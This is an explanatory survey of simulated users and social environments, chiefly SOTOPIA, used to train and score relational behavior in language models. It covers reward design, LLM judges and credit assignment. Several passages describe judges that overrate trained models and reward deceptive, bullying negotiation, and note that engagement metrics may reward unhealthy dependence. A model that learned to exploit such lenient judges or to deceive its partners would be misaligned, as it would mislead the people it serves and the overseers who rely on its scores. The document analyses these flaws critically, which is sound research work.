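# Simulated users and social environments for training relational behavior in language models

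## What are simulated users and simulated social environments, and why train on them?

A simulated user is a computer program, today usually a language model, that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test another system without recruiting a person for every exchange. A simulated social environment is software that sets a scene, gives characters goals and private information, runs their interaction and scores it. Researchers built the first statistical simulators in the late 1990s for spoken systems that handled tasks such as flight booking. They now use language models as simulators to teach other language models how to treat a friend, a customer or a user over a whole conversation. A language model that plays the other person is called a *simulated partner*, and one that plays the user of an AI assistant is called a *user simulator*.

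Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologizes, declines to discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) uses this exchange to show how much our judgment of the reply depends on the chatbot's role. The reply looks like a programming error if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it can pass for a sensible limit on what the conversation is for if the chatbot is a math tutor or a sales agent. Earlier turns also matter. The same refusal would be a rebuff if the math tutor had spent the previous ten minutes asking about the student's week and encouraging them to confide in it.

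Someone who rates one reply at a time can take the role and the earlier turns into account, given the transcript, but can't see where the reply leads, such as whether the student comes back to the lesson or stops answering. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method of tuning models toward replies that people prefer, mostly rewards the immediate response. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. A model can earn high ratings for drafting a good introduction and then for listing good conclusions, but still leave the user with pieces that don't fit together. It would have served the user better by asking whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction.

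The link between a single utterance and the outcome is even weaker in social conversation. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, point out that a misleading claim may win a negotiation, while a remark that doesn't directly advance the deal may build the rapport that makes it possible. *SocialRL* (2026) argues that training on single turns produces short-sighted models, which struggle when pursuing a goal strains the relationship.

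*Relational behavior* is conduct toward another party that depends on the relationship and on past interactions. A *relational norm* is a standard for what people in a given relationship or role owe each other. Earp and colleagues break such norms down into four functions that a relationship may be expected to serve, or not to serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Under a care norm, people give according to need and expect no particular return, while under a transaction norm they keep track of what they give and expect something comparable back. A parent who fails to feed a hungry child breaks a strong care norm, but a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a non-paying customer may not break any. In a US sample, norms measured this way predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The model describes what people expect of a parent or a boss,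 and Earp and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't establish whether those expectations are right.

### Two setups

Researchers put models into simulated conversations in two ways. In the first, the model being trained plays a character with a persona and a private goal, and talks to another character whose goal it can't see. SOTOPIA, the best-known social environment, uses this setup. In the second, the model plays itself, an AI assistant, and talks to a simulated user who wants something from it.

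*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes human–human from human–AI simulation in nearly the same way. In human–human simulation, both speakers have a profile (demographics, knowledge, personal history), while in human–AI simulation only the simulated human has one and the AI answers with its default character.

A social environment can cover many kinds of relationships, from a quarrel between siblings to a salary negotiation, but the model practices them as somebody else. An AI companion may not owe its user what a human friend owes a friend. Earp and colleagues treat that as an open question, since AI systems don't tire and probably have no conscious experience. The assistant setup trains the model in the role it will occupy, but covers a much narrower range of relationships.

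### Learning from whole conversations

Both setups commonly use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model being trained is the *policy*, which chooses each utterance based on the conversation so far. A complete conversation with the partner is an *episode*. Each episode, or each utterance in it, receives a numerical *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make utterances that led to high rewards more likely.

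*A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains why simply imitating good conversations was not enough for the older booking systems. Recorded dialogues can show which conversations ended well, but not which move would have been best at each point, so a system that learns by example picks up the most common strategy and has no way to find the optimal one. Reinforcement learning needs only a definition of success, such as a large positive reward for a completed flight booking and a small penalty for every action along the way.

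A conversation between friends has no clear measure of success, such as a completed booking, so researchers often take the reward from an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the conversation against written criteria. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had two judge models score each finished conversation with a whole number from 0 to 10 and used the average as the reward. They capped episodes at five exchanges. In WildChat, a large public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT, 91% of conversations fit within that limit, but it leaves very little time for a relationship to develop.

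The reward is the most important design decision in training relational behavior. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists the number of turns per session as something to minimize in task-completion systems and maximize in social chatbots. Microsoft optimized XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with more than 660 million users by 2018, for more turns per session. A long session may reflect good company or unhealthy dependence, and counting turns doesn't distinguish the two.

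### The decision process

The mathematical model behind this training is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a description of an agent that acts step by step in a world it sees only in part. Yu and colleagues write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, O, T, Z, R \rangle$. For a conversation the parts are as follows:

- $S$ is the set of social states, including what each party wants, believes and feels.
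- $A$ is the set of actions, meaning utterances and also gestures such as a smile or a hug.
- $O$ is the set of observations. The policy observes the dialogue history and contextual cues, and the partner's private goals, beliefs and emotions stay hidden.
- $T$ is the transition function, which determines how the state changes after an action.
- $Z$ is the observation function, which determines what part of the state the policy gets to see.
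- $R$ is the reward function.

In a board game the rules supply $T$. In a conversation the other person does, because what happens after an utterance is whatever they make of it. Suh and colleagues put it this way for assistants: the user, human or simulated, is the environment's transition function. The probability of a whole conversation then splits into two kinds of factor. In the notation of Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, with $c_t$ for the conversation up to turn $t$, $u$ for user turns and $a$ for assistant turns, it is

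$$P(\mathcal{T}) = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_U(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\; P_A(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1}).$$

Training the assistant against a fixed simulator changes only $P_A$. The simulator supplies $P_U$, so it determines which situations the assistant can practice. If the simulated user never sulks, the assistant won't learn how to respond to sulking, however good the reward function is.

The policy tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the episode. Schatzmann and colleagues write this sum as $\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ puts nearly all the weight on the partner's next reaction. With $\gamma$ close to 1, an awkward question can be worth asking now if it leads to higher rewards ten turns later.

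Hidden goals make the problem realistic, and designers can also use them to evaluate the assistant. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, the simulated user has an intent, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, that the judge sees and the assistant doesn't. The judge can therefore check whether the assistant worked out the intent from the conversation alone. In practice, many researchers simplify the problem. Yu and colleagues treat the dialogue history plus the policy's own goal as if it were the full state, which lets them use standard algorithms. This state includes the partner's feelings only insofar as they show in the words.

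### Why simulate at all

The obvious reason to train on simulated users is cost. Reinforcement learning needs a large number of conversations, and Gao and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on live users is expensive in many domains.

Recorded conversations are cheaper, but they cover few of the situations that can arise. Schatzmann and colleagues mention a project with on the order of $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states, at a time when annotated collections typically held about a thousand dialogues. Larger collections cover more, but a more basic problem remains: a recording only shows how a person responded to the reply they actually got. If the policy tries a different reply, the recording doesn't show how that person would have reacted. A simulator can respond to any reply. It can also continue the same conversation several times from the same point, which a person can't do. Wu and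 colleagues use this to estimate the long-run effect of a response.

Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from contact with undertrained models. I expect little disagreement with this reason in the case of relational behavior, because a model learning by trial and error how to answer someone in distress would otherwise make its mistakes with real people.

All of this requires a good simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues wanted simulated users to vary across conversations as much as real people do, and each user to remain the same person within a conversation, with a steady level of expertise and patience. It is hard to meet both requirements at once.

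### Producing turns and giving feedback

Yu and colleagues write that a reinforcement learning environment must generate interactions and supply feedback on them. Most user simulators only generate the interactions and leave the feedback to an outside judge. Naous and colleagues object that the judge's assessment may correlate poorly with the user's own, and that calling a judge throughout training takes a lot of computation.

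Users often don't say what they think of a reply. Someone who gets an incomplete answer may rephrase the request instead of complaining. When Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label the reactions in WildChat, about 14% of the labeled user turns contained criticism, 1% contained praise, and 85% were neutral. They therefore trained a simulator that writes a hidden note before each user turn, with a first-person thought about the assistant's last reply and a rating from 1 to 5. Using those ratings as the reward produced assistants about as good as those trained with an outside judge, with less than half the computation. However, the hidden thoughts in the training data are Gemini's guesses from the transcripts, and no user reported them. Because the same simulator plays the user and rates the replies, a mistaken picture of the user also distorts both the conversation and its score.

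### Simulators before and after language models

*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) gave the field its mathematical basis by treating the design of a dialogue system as an optimization problem and mapping it to a Markov decision process. The same three researchers had proposed a statistical simulated user in 1997, a bigram model that picks the user's next action based only on the system's last action. Its answers can therefore be inconsistent. Schatzmann and colleagues give the example of a simulated traveler who is flying from New York and, when asked for a destination, answers New York. Later designs gave the simulated user a fixed goal, and then a crude memory of what it had already mentioned.

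The best-known simulator of this generation comes from *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007). Its simulated user has a goal, such as getting the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about price, a correction goes on the stack above the answer about price. Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's parameters by hand, without any dialogue data, and trained a policy on about 60,000 simulated dialogues, with 20 points for success and a one-point penalty per turn. When 40 people tried the policy, 145 of their 160 dialogues (90.6%) ended with a correct recommendation, even though the speech recognizer got about 30% of the words wrong. For a narrow task, then, a crude simulator was enough to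 train a policy that worked with people, though Schatzmann and colleagues cautioned that it wasn't necessarily the best policy.

That simulated user had a goal and things to say, but no opinion of the system it was talking to. With a language model, a developer can now write a prompt asking for an impatient customer or a hurt friend and get replies to match. Ni and colleagues stress that this approach is general and inexpensive, since one pretrained model can simulate people across many domains, while earlier simulators for recommendation systems needed large amounts of user data and served a single purpose. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes developers using the new simulators for reinforcement learning, for producing synthetic training conversations, and for evaluating finished systems.

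A *role-playing simulator* is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a person. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a simulator of Chinese-speaking users, cites recent findings that prompting alone isn't enough because models tuned with human feedback differ fundamentally from human users. The main alternative is a *fine-tuned simulator*, a model that developers train further on what real people wrote so that it produces the human side of the conversation.

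## How does SOTOPIA stage and score a social interaction?

SOTOPIA uses role-playing simulators for both sides of a conversation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to test how well language models pursue social goals, and other groups have since trained models in it. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds each task from a scenario, two characters and a goal for each character that is hidden from the other. In one example, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for \$100. The buyer's goal is to get it for \$80, and the seller's goal is to sell it for \$90. No price meets both goals, so at least one of them has to accept a worse deal than they wanted, or there is no sale.

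### Scene, characters and relationship

Most scenarios contain some conflict of this kind because Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to write them around a point on which the two sides might disagree at first. Of the 90 scenarios, 60 are based on short descriptions of everyday situations in existing datasets. The other 30 follow templates for haggling over second-hand goods and for finding out whether two people have a mutual friend. The researchers corrected the drafts by hand and discarded about 10% of them.

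GPT-4 also wrote the 40 characters, aged 21 to 63. Each profile gives the character's name, age, gender, pronouns, occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, decision-making style, one piece of public information and one secret. Sasha Ramirez, for instance, is a 42-year-old police officer, outgoing but anxious, who once covered something up for her brother. Some scenarios restrict who can appear in them, such as a family dinner, which needs relatives. Zhou and colleagues drew five suitable pairs of characters for each scenario, which makes 450 tasks.

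The relationship between the two characters determines how much of the other's profile each one can see:

| Relationship | Visible part of the other's profile |
|---|---|
| Family | Everything except the secret |
| Friend | Everything except the secret |
| Romantic partner | Everything except the secret |
| Acquaintance | Name, occupation, pronouns and public information |
| Stranger | Nothing |

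If the buyer and the seller are strangers, they haggle without knowing each other's values. If they are friends, the buyer might see that the seller values kindness over achievement, and can plead a tight budget instead of arguing about what the chair is worth. Zhou and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Pointing out that texting is rude may work best with a partner who values conformity, while saying that it hurts may work better with a caring partner.

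GPT-4 wrote a background story for each pair, but Zhou and colleagues didn't use the stories in their experiments. Two friends in the experiments therefore know each other's values and personality but have no shared past. For example, the buyer can't remind the seller that she helped him move house last year.

### One episode, turn by turn

At each turn, the model playing a character receives the scenario, its own profile and goal, the visible part of the other profile, and everything that has happened so far. It then chooses to speak, communicate without words (a smile or a hug), take a physical action (playing music), do nothing, or leave. Unless it does nothing or leaves, it also writes out what the character says or does. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), which builds on SOTOPIA, describes the reply as a small structured record that the software decodes into the action.

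The chair sale might open with the buyer admiring the chair and offering \$65. The seller shakes his head, which counts as his turn. The buyer then asks how old the chair is, and the seller tells her. The characters strictly alternate turns. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, so each character gets at most ten. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it.

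The environment adds each action to the history and passes the history on. It has no representation of the chair, the patio or the money. If the buyer writes that she carries the chair to her car, the only effect is on how the seller responds in the next turn.

SOTOPIA extends the decision process described earlier to $N$ characters with partly conflicting interests. The characters take turns, with character $i$ acting at step $t$ when $t \equiv i \pmod N$, and $N$ is 2 in all the experiments. Each character's reward is now a vector of scores on seven dimensions instead of a single number, so an episode of the chair sale ends with fourteen scores, seven for each character.

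### The seven dimensions

A judge, either GPT-4 or a human rater, reads the finished episode and both characters' private goals. For each dimension, the judge writes down its reasoning and then gives a whole-number score.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the character acted naturally and in keeping with its profile |
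| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character gained new and important information |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character revealed something it wanted to keep private |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the interaction improved or damaged the relationship, and the character's standing or reputation |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke social norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, now or in the long run |

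The scales for secrets and social rules have a maximum of zero because Zhou and colleagues expect characters to be discreet and behave decently, and give them no credit for doing so.

SOTOPIA's instructions for human raters explain the scores with examples. On relationship, a 5 means a change as large as strangers becoming best friends, a −5 means the two people will never speak to each other again, and an ordinary agreement gets 0 or 1. On social rules, a felony gets −10, while someone who keeps haggling after the other person has thrown in a pizza and dessert loses only a little. The pizza counts as one point of material benefit.

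### Two endings for the chair sale

Suppose the buyer and the seller are strangers. In one ending, the buyer falsely claims that a shop down the road has the same chair for \$70. She calls the seller a cheat and keeps pressing him until he gives in at \$80 and tells her not to come back. In the other, she asks where the chair came from and learns that it belonged to his grandmother. She admits she had hoped to spend less, they agree on \$88, and he gives her his number in case she wants the matching table.

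Both endings are invented, and so are the following scores for the buyer, but they roughly follow the raters' instructions:

| Dimension | Bullied down to \$80 | Friendly deal at \$88 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 10 | 4 |
| Believability | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 3 |
| Secret | 0 | 0 |
| Relationship | −3 | 2 |
| Social rules | −3 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the seven | 2.0 | 2.6 |

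Bullying scores six points higher than the friendly deal on goal completion. The mean of all seven dimensions, which researchers often report as an overall score, is slightly higher for the friendly deal. But that result depends on the judge spotting the lie, and nothing in the scenario establishes whether the shop exists. A judge who believed the buyer and deducted a single point for rudeness would raise the mean for bullying to 2.3. The relationship score is also an outsider's estimate, since nobody asks the seller, or the model playing him, what he now thinks of the buyer.

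### How well GPT-4 matched human raters

To test whether GPT-4 could replace human judges, Zhou and colleagues had two people rate each of 222 episodes. They accepted only 43 of 235 candidates as raters. They then calculated the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

When models played the characters, GPT-4's scores correlated with human judges' scores at 0.71 for goal completion, 0.62 for material benefits, 0.56 for relationship, 0.45 for believability, 0.33 for both knowledge and social rules, and 0.22 for secrets. When people played the characters, the correlation rose to 0.78 for goal completion and 0.42 for social rules, but fell to 0.49 for relationship, 0.34 for material benefits, 0.27 for believability and 0.19 for knowledge. There is no figure for secrets in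 this case. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human judges on some dimensions when models play, but only on goal completion when people do.

GPT-4 also scored too high more often than too low when its scores differed from people's, especially on secrets and social rules. A bully like the buyer in the first ending benefits from this leniency.

The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. With each scale merged into five bins, the raters' agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.38 for goal completion and 0.16 for relationship, the lowest of the seven scales. The rate of pairwise agreement for relationship was 95%, so the two raters' scores were probably close but often fell on different sides of a bin's edge. The ratings are good enough to tell a reconciliation from a falling-out, but I wouldn't rely on them to distinguish a relationship score of 1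 from a 2.

### Models and people in 2023

In SOTOPIA's first results, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 on goal completion across different partners, followed by GPT-3.5 at 6.45, Llama-2-70b-chat at 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat at 4.10. The models ranked in the same order on relationship, with scores from 1.94 down to 0.58. A weak partner made the other character do worse. In one episode, the characters had to find a mutual friend, and GPT-4 failed because Llama-2 kept ignoring its questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out.

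GPT-4 was no better than the other models at keeping secrets. When it played Sasha Ramirez, who was supposed to persuade a fellow death-row inmate to confess, it began by revealing what she had covered up for her brother.

To compare models with people, Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, a set they called SOTOPIA-hard. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. On goal completion, GPT-4 scored 4.85, its human partners scored 5.95, and people talking to other people scored 6.15. Human raters found a similar gap, scoring GPT-4 at 5.25 and its partners at 6.53. Some of the gap may come from the selection, since tasks chosen for GPT-4's low scores tend to make it look bad, although they were also hard for the other models.

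GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. Before answering, it habitually repeated what the other person had said, while people just answered. It also bargained badly. As the buyer of a phone with a target of \$454, it sometimes opened at exactly \$454, so any concession took it over the target. A person in the same role opened at \$400. When two characters wanted to listen to different music, GPT-4 tended to suggest taking turns, while people tended to hold out for their own choice.

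The people didn't clearly behave better than GPT-4. Their relationship scores were about the same (0.60 against GPT-4's 0.70), and they lost 0.60 points on social rules, while GPT-4 lost none. Only the difference in goal completion was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with people achieving more of their goals by pushing harder. Offering to take turns with the music is a failure of persistence if only the goal score counts, but many people would want a friend to offer it.

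### Does SOTOPIA still separate models?

The gaps between general-purpose models have since narrowed. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, ran all 450 tasks with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. Seven general models, none newer than early 2025, scored between 7.82 and 8.42 on goal completion. Models built for long reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than GPT-4o. After training on similar scenarios, a small model with 7 billion parameters rose from 6.71 to 8.78, above all seven.

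*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the models of late 2026. The researchers rewrote social situations from SOTOPIA into 180 new scenarios with outcomes that a program can check. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. In the first version, she can present and wants him to review her slides. In the second, she can't attend. If Leo tells her not to worry and offers to take over, he sounds kind in both versions, but his plan works only if she can't attend.

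After the conversation, each character separately records what the two agreed on. The program checks whether the records match and whether the plan suits both characters' private circumstances. An LLM judge then checks whether the conversation supports the plan. Kang and colleagues also had the judge rate the conversations on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions.

Twelve of the thirteen models scored between 9.12 and 9.75 on goal completion, while their success on the checked outcomes ranged from 50% to 83%. Four of them show how little the two measures have to do with each other at this level:

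| Model | Goal completion (0 to 10) | Checked success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 81% |

Across all thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a goal score of at least 8 failed the check, because the judge gave high scores to conversations that sounded successful.

The three models with the highest checked success scored between 1.99 and 2.22 for relationship, below GPT-4o's 2.68. The highest relationship score, 3.10, went to Qwen3.8-Max, which was also the judge. Perhaps the stronger models were more businesslike, or perhaps the judge gave higher scores to its own style, but the scores alone aren't enough to test either explanation.

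These scenarios are about coordination, and most let both sides get what they need. The hard tasks involve sharper conflicts, and scores on them can still improve, but they depend heavily on the partner. *SocialRL* reports that GPT-5.5's goal score on SOTOPIA-hard ranges from 6.95 against another copy of itself to 8.77 against the small Qwen3-8B. In 2023 a weak partner lowered everyone's scores, but here scores were higher with weaker partners, probably because a capable opponent with a conflicting goal concedes less.

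Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. GPT-4o scored 8.19 in Wang and colleagues' study and 9.12 in Kang and colleagues' study, which used different scenarios, a different partner and a different judge. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses GPT-5 as the judge. SOTOPIA-hard referred to 20 tasks in the original study, but *SOTOPIA-Ω* uses the name for a set of 70. A goal score on the ordinary tasks can still identify a weak model. I would trust a comparison between strong models only if it used the same partner and judge, and preferably also checked what the characters had actually agreed to.

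### Repeated episodes and groups

Every SOTOPIA episode starts fresh, so characters can't keep or break a promise from an earlier episode, and they don't have to live with the consequences of what they do. The character who bullies the seller in the chair sale, for example, never has to meet the seller again. The relationship score is a forecast made when the conversation ends. Zhou et al. also note some narrower gaps, such as the lack of colleagues and classmates among the relationship types.

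*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) links 40 episodes between the same two characters and gives each character a memory of the earlier ones. Some episodes are unrelated, while others build on each other, as when one character keeps asking the other to donate to another charity and persuading them gets harder once they have already given.

Goel and Zhu compared two kinds of memory. The first was the complete record of all earlier episodes. The second was a 200- to 300-word summary of each one, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics worked, and what the character had learned about the other person.

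They also made the believability score stricter, because GPT-4 as a judge overlooked obvious failures once the history got long. They added a checklist of eight faults, including repeated sentences, ignored questions and taking on the other character's personality. Each fault costs five points:

$$\text{BEL} = \max(\text{initial score} - 5k,\ 0),$$

where $k$ is the number of faults. Two faults are enough to wipe out even a perfect 10.

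GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became less believable and worse at completing their goals over the 40 episodes when they had the complete record as memory. GPT-4o declined most. The models confused their own character with the other one and pursued goals from earlier episodes. People who played in the same setting with a model as their partner stayed at a high level throughout. When the models had summaries instead, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 also stayed near the maximum, and Llama 3.1 declined less than with the complete record.

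That success came partly from the tasks, most of which a character could handle without remembering anything. When Goel and Zhu wrote five scenarios that required remembering earlier episodes, the models remained believable but their goal scores dropped sharply, while people's did not. All of these models are now old, so the result is little evidence of what current ones can do. The method still matters because it shows that a long chain of episodes tests memory only if the later episodes depend on the earlier ones.

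A bigger gap for relational behavior is that Goel and Zhu scored only believability and goal completion, not the relationship dimension, and drew all 40 episodes to suit the pair's original relationship type. Two friends get 40 scenarios for friends, even if one cheats the other in the third. The characters may remember the betrayal, but it doesn't affect which scenarios follow, and no score measures whether they reconcile.

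Groups have received less attention. The original design allows any number of characters, but Zhou and colleagues only tested pairs. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) supports simulations with more than two parties and lets researchers set them up in ordinary language through a web page. *SOTOPIA-ToM* (2026), which Kang and colleagues cite, extends the setting to how characters seek information and protect privacy. A third character would change even the chair sale. SOTOPIA's relationship score already covers the buyer's reputation, but no one besides the seller is there to judge her. If a neighbor with a table to sell heard her call the seller a cheat, the neighbor might refuse to sell it to her.

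## How are models trained inside SOTOPIA?

Training in SOTOPIA usually starts from recorded episodes in which two models talk to each other, and each is given its own character's goal but not the other's. Having one model write both sides in a single pass would take less compute, and many developers have produced chatbot training dialogues that way. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) examined how this shortcut affects the conversations and a model trained on them.

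### Why one model shouldn't write both sides

They ran SOTOPIA's scenarios in three modes. In script mode, one model gets both characters' profiles and private goals and writes the whole conversation. Agents mode is SOTOPIA's normal setup, with two agents. Mind readers mode also uses two agents but shows each the other's goal and secret. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, each generated 450 conversations per mode, and GPT-4 scored goal completion.

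Scripts scored significantly higher than agents. When the characters had to find a mutual friend, mind readers did about as well as scripts, so the hidden information explains the gap there. It doesn't explain the gap in haggling, where mind readers knew everything the script writer knew and still did significantly worse. In the chair sale, two agents may well part without a deal, but a script writer doesn't have to persuade anyone and can have one character give in. Scripts of haggling ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for agents.

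Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and ran it again in agents mode. People now found its conversations no less natural than the scripts. Its goal scores rose overall but stayed well below those of the scripts, and they barely changed when the task was to find a mutual friend. Most of the improvement came from haggling, where the share of conversations ending in a sale rose from 30% to 93%. The model had probably learned the scripts' agreeable style without learning to bargain.

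The reason is that the model was trained to imitate a script writer who had information the model lacked. It learned to predict the next utterance $r$ from its instructions $i$, the context $c$, its own goal $g$ and the history $h$, or $p(r \mid i, c, g, h)$, but the writer had chosen $r$ knowing the other side's private information as well. Without that information, the model could at best learn the writer's behavior averaged over everything the information might have been. Because the writer already knew who the mutual friend was, the friend's name came up on average 13% of the way through the scripts, compared with 39% for agents. The fine-tuned model also learned to give a name early, but nothing in its input showed which name was right. In one conversation it asked about a Chris and then a Demetrius, and the partner knew neither. An agent without this training read out five names from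 its list and found the friend.

A script about comforting a friend would have the same flaw. If the comforter always guesses what is troubling the friend, a model trained on the script learns to guess when it should ask.

### Imitating an expert, then its own best episodes

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model in two steps, giving whoever plays a character only that character's information. In the first step, behavior cloning, GPT-4 plays the characters and a smaller model learns to reproduce its utterances. Because GPT-4 saw only one side's information, the smaller model doesn't learn to imitate decisions based on facts it lacks. In the second step, self-reinforcement, the smaller model plays its own episodes, an LLM judge rates them, and the model trains further on the highest-rated ones.

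Wang and colleagues use such a filter for imitation, the first step of a later method. For each scenario, they take five conversations and keep each character's two best. If the first character did best in the fourth and fifth conversations and the second character did best in the third and fifth, they keep three conversations, and the fifth is an example for both roles.

With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the GPT-4 expert's goal completion and kept its general knowledge. But *SOTOPIA-π* also reports that LLM judges overestimate models trained this way. This is to be expected, because the filter keeps the episodes that the judge rated highly, including those rated too highly, so the student learns whatever caused those errors along with any real skill.

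Yu and colleagues later repeated the method with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4o rated the trained model 6.84 for goal completion, while human raters gave it 5.41. LLM judges also tend to be lenient toward untrained models, so the training may not account for the whole 1.43-point gap.

In the same experiments, the second step, self-reinforcement, raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.84 on the hard scenarios and lowered it from 7.80 to 7.36 on the full set. One likely reason is that the filter accepts or rejects whole episodes. It therefore keeps clumsy remarks from successful conversations as good examples and discards good remarks from failed ones.

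### Credit for each utterance

Yu and colleagues instead propose SOTOPIA-RL, which gives every utterance its own reward. GPT-4o first plays both sides in 100 scenarios, and a judge gives each character a goal score $G$. GPT-4o then rates each of the character's utterances in the finished conversation from 0 (no effect on the outcome) to 3 (a decisive effect). It is instructed to consider how the partner responded, to avoid giving the top rating to more than one utterance, and to give at most 1 to anything said after the character has reached the goal.

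Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rating becomes the attribution $\mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$ of utterance $a_t$ in episode $\tau$. The reward is

$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau).$$

Take the seller in the friendly version of the chair sale. He wanted \$90 and got \$88, so suppose the judge gives him $G = 9$:

| What the seller says | Attribution | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The chair was his grandmother's, and where will the buyer put it? | 1/3 | 3 |
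| He'd take a bit less from someone who will look after it | 2/3 | 6 |
| She can have it for \$88 | 1 | 9 |

If the sale had fallen through and the judge had given him a 2, the same attributions would yield 0.67, 1.33 and 2, so a good move in a failed conversation still gets a small reward.

The three rewards add up to 18, twice the score they come from. That looks untidy, but the tidier alternatives did worse. Yu and colleagues trained the model with four ways of dividing the credit, using only the goal score, and tested each on the hard scenarios:

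| Method | Rewards in the example | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Every utterance gets the full score | 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| One decisive utterance gets everything | 0, 0, 9 | 6.64 |
| The rewards add up to the score | 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 6.74 |
| Each utterance gets its own attribution | 3, 6, 9 | 7.21 |

All four models started from the imitation-trained model, which scored 6.76. None of the first three reinforcement learning methods improved on that score, and rewarding every utterance equally made the model much worse.

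A reward based on the goal alone undervalues the remark about the grandmother. Yu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with SOTOPIA's scores for relationship and knowledge. Because the scales differ, they first rescale the rewards within each dimension $d$ so that the lowest, $m_d$, becomes 0 and the highest, $M_d$, becomes 1. They then average the three results:

$$z_{t,d} = \frac{r_{t,d} - m_d}{M_d - m_d}, \qquad r_t = \frac{z_{t,\text{goal}} + z_{t,\text{rel}} + z_{t,\text{know}}}{3}.$$

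Suppose for simplicity that the minimum and maximum come only from the seller's three utterances. His goal rewards of 3, 6 and 9 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If his relationship rewards are 2, 1.33 and 0, they become 1, 0.67 and 0, and if his knowledge rewards are 2, 0 and 0, they become 1, 0 and 0. The averages for the three utterances are then 0.67, 0.39 and 0.33, so the friendly opening has the highest combined reward even though it helped least with the price.

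The formula may favor harmful utterances over helpful ones when a conversation ends in a quarrel. The relationship score is then negative, say −3, and the instructions ask for high attributions for utterances that helped the relationship. An apology with an attribution of 1 would therefore get −3, which is lower than the 0 for an insult with an attribution of 0. This probably happened rarely, because models in SOTOPIA seldom quarrel, but quarrels are among the situations where a model could learn the most about relationships.

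### The reward model and the policy

GPT-4o can only assign these attributions in hindsight, but during reinforcement learning the policy produces new utterances before anyone knows how the conversation would continue. Yu and colleagues therefore train a *reward model*, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that takes the conversation so far and one candidate utterance and predicts the reward $r_t$. Training minimizes the average squared difference between this prediction and the hindsight reward.

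The final policy scored 7.81 when GPT-4o rated the training utterances with the whole conversation in view. When GPT-4o rated them without seeing the rest of the conversation, the policy scored 6.69, again no better than imitation.

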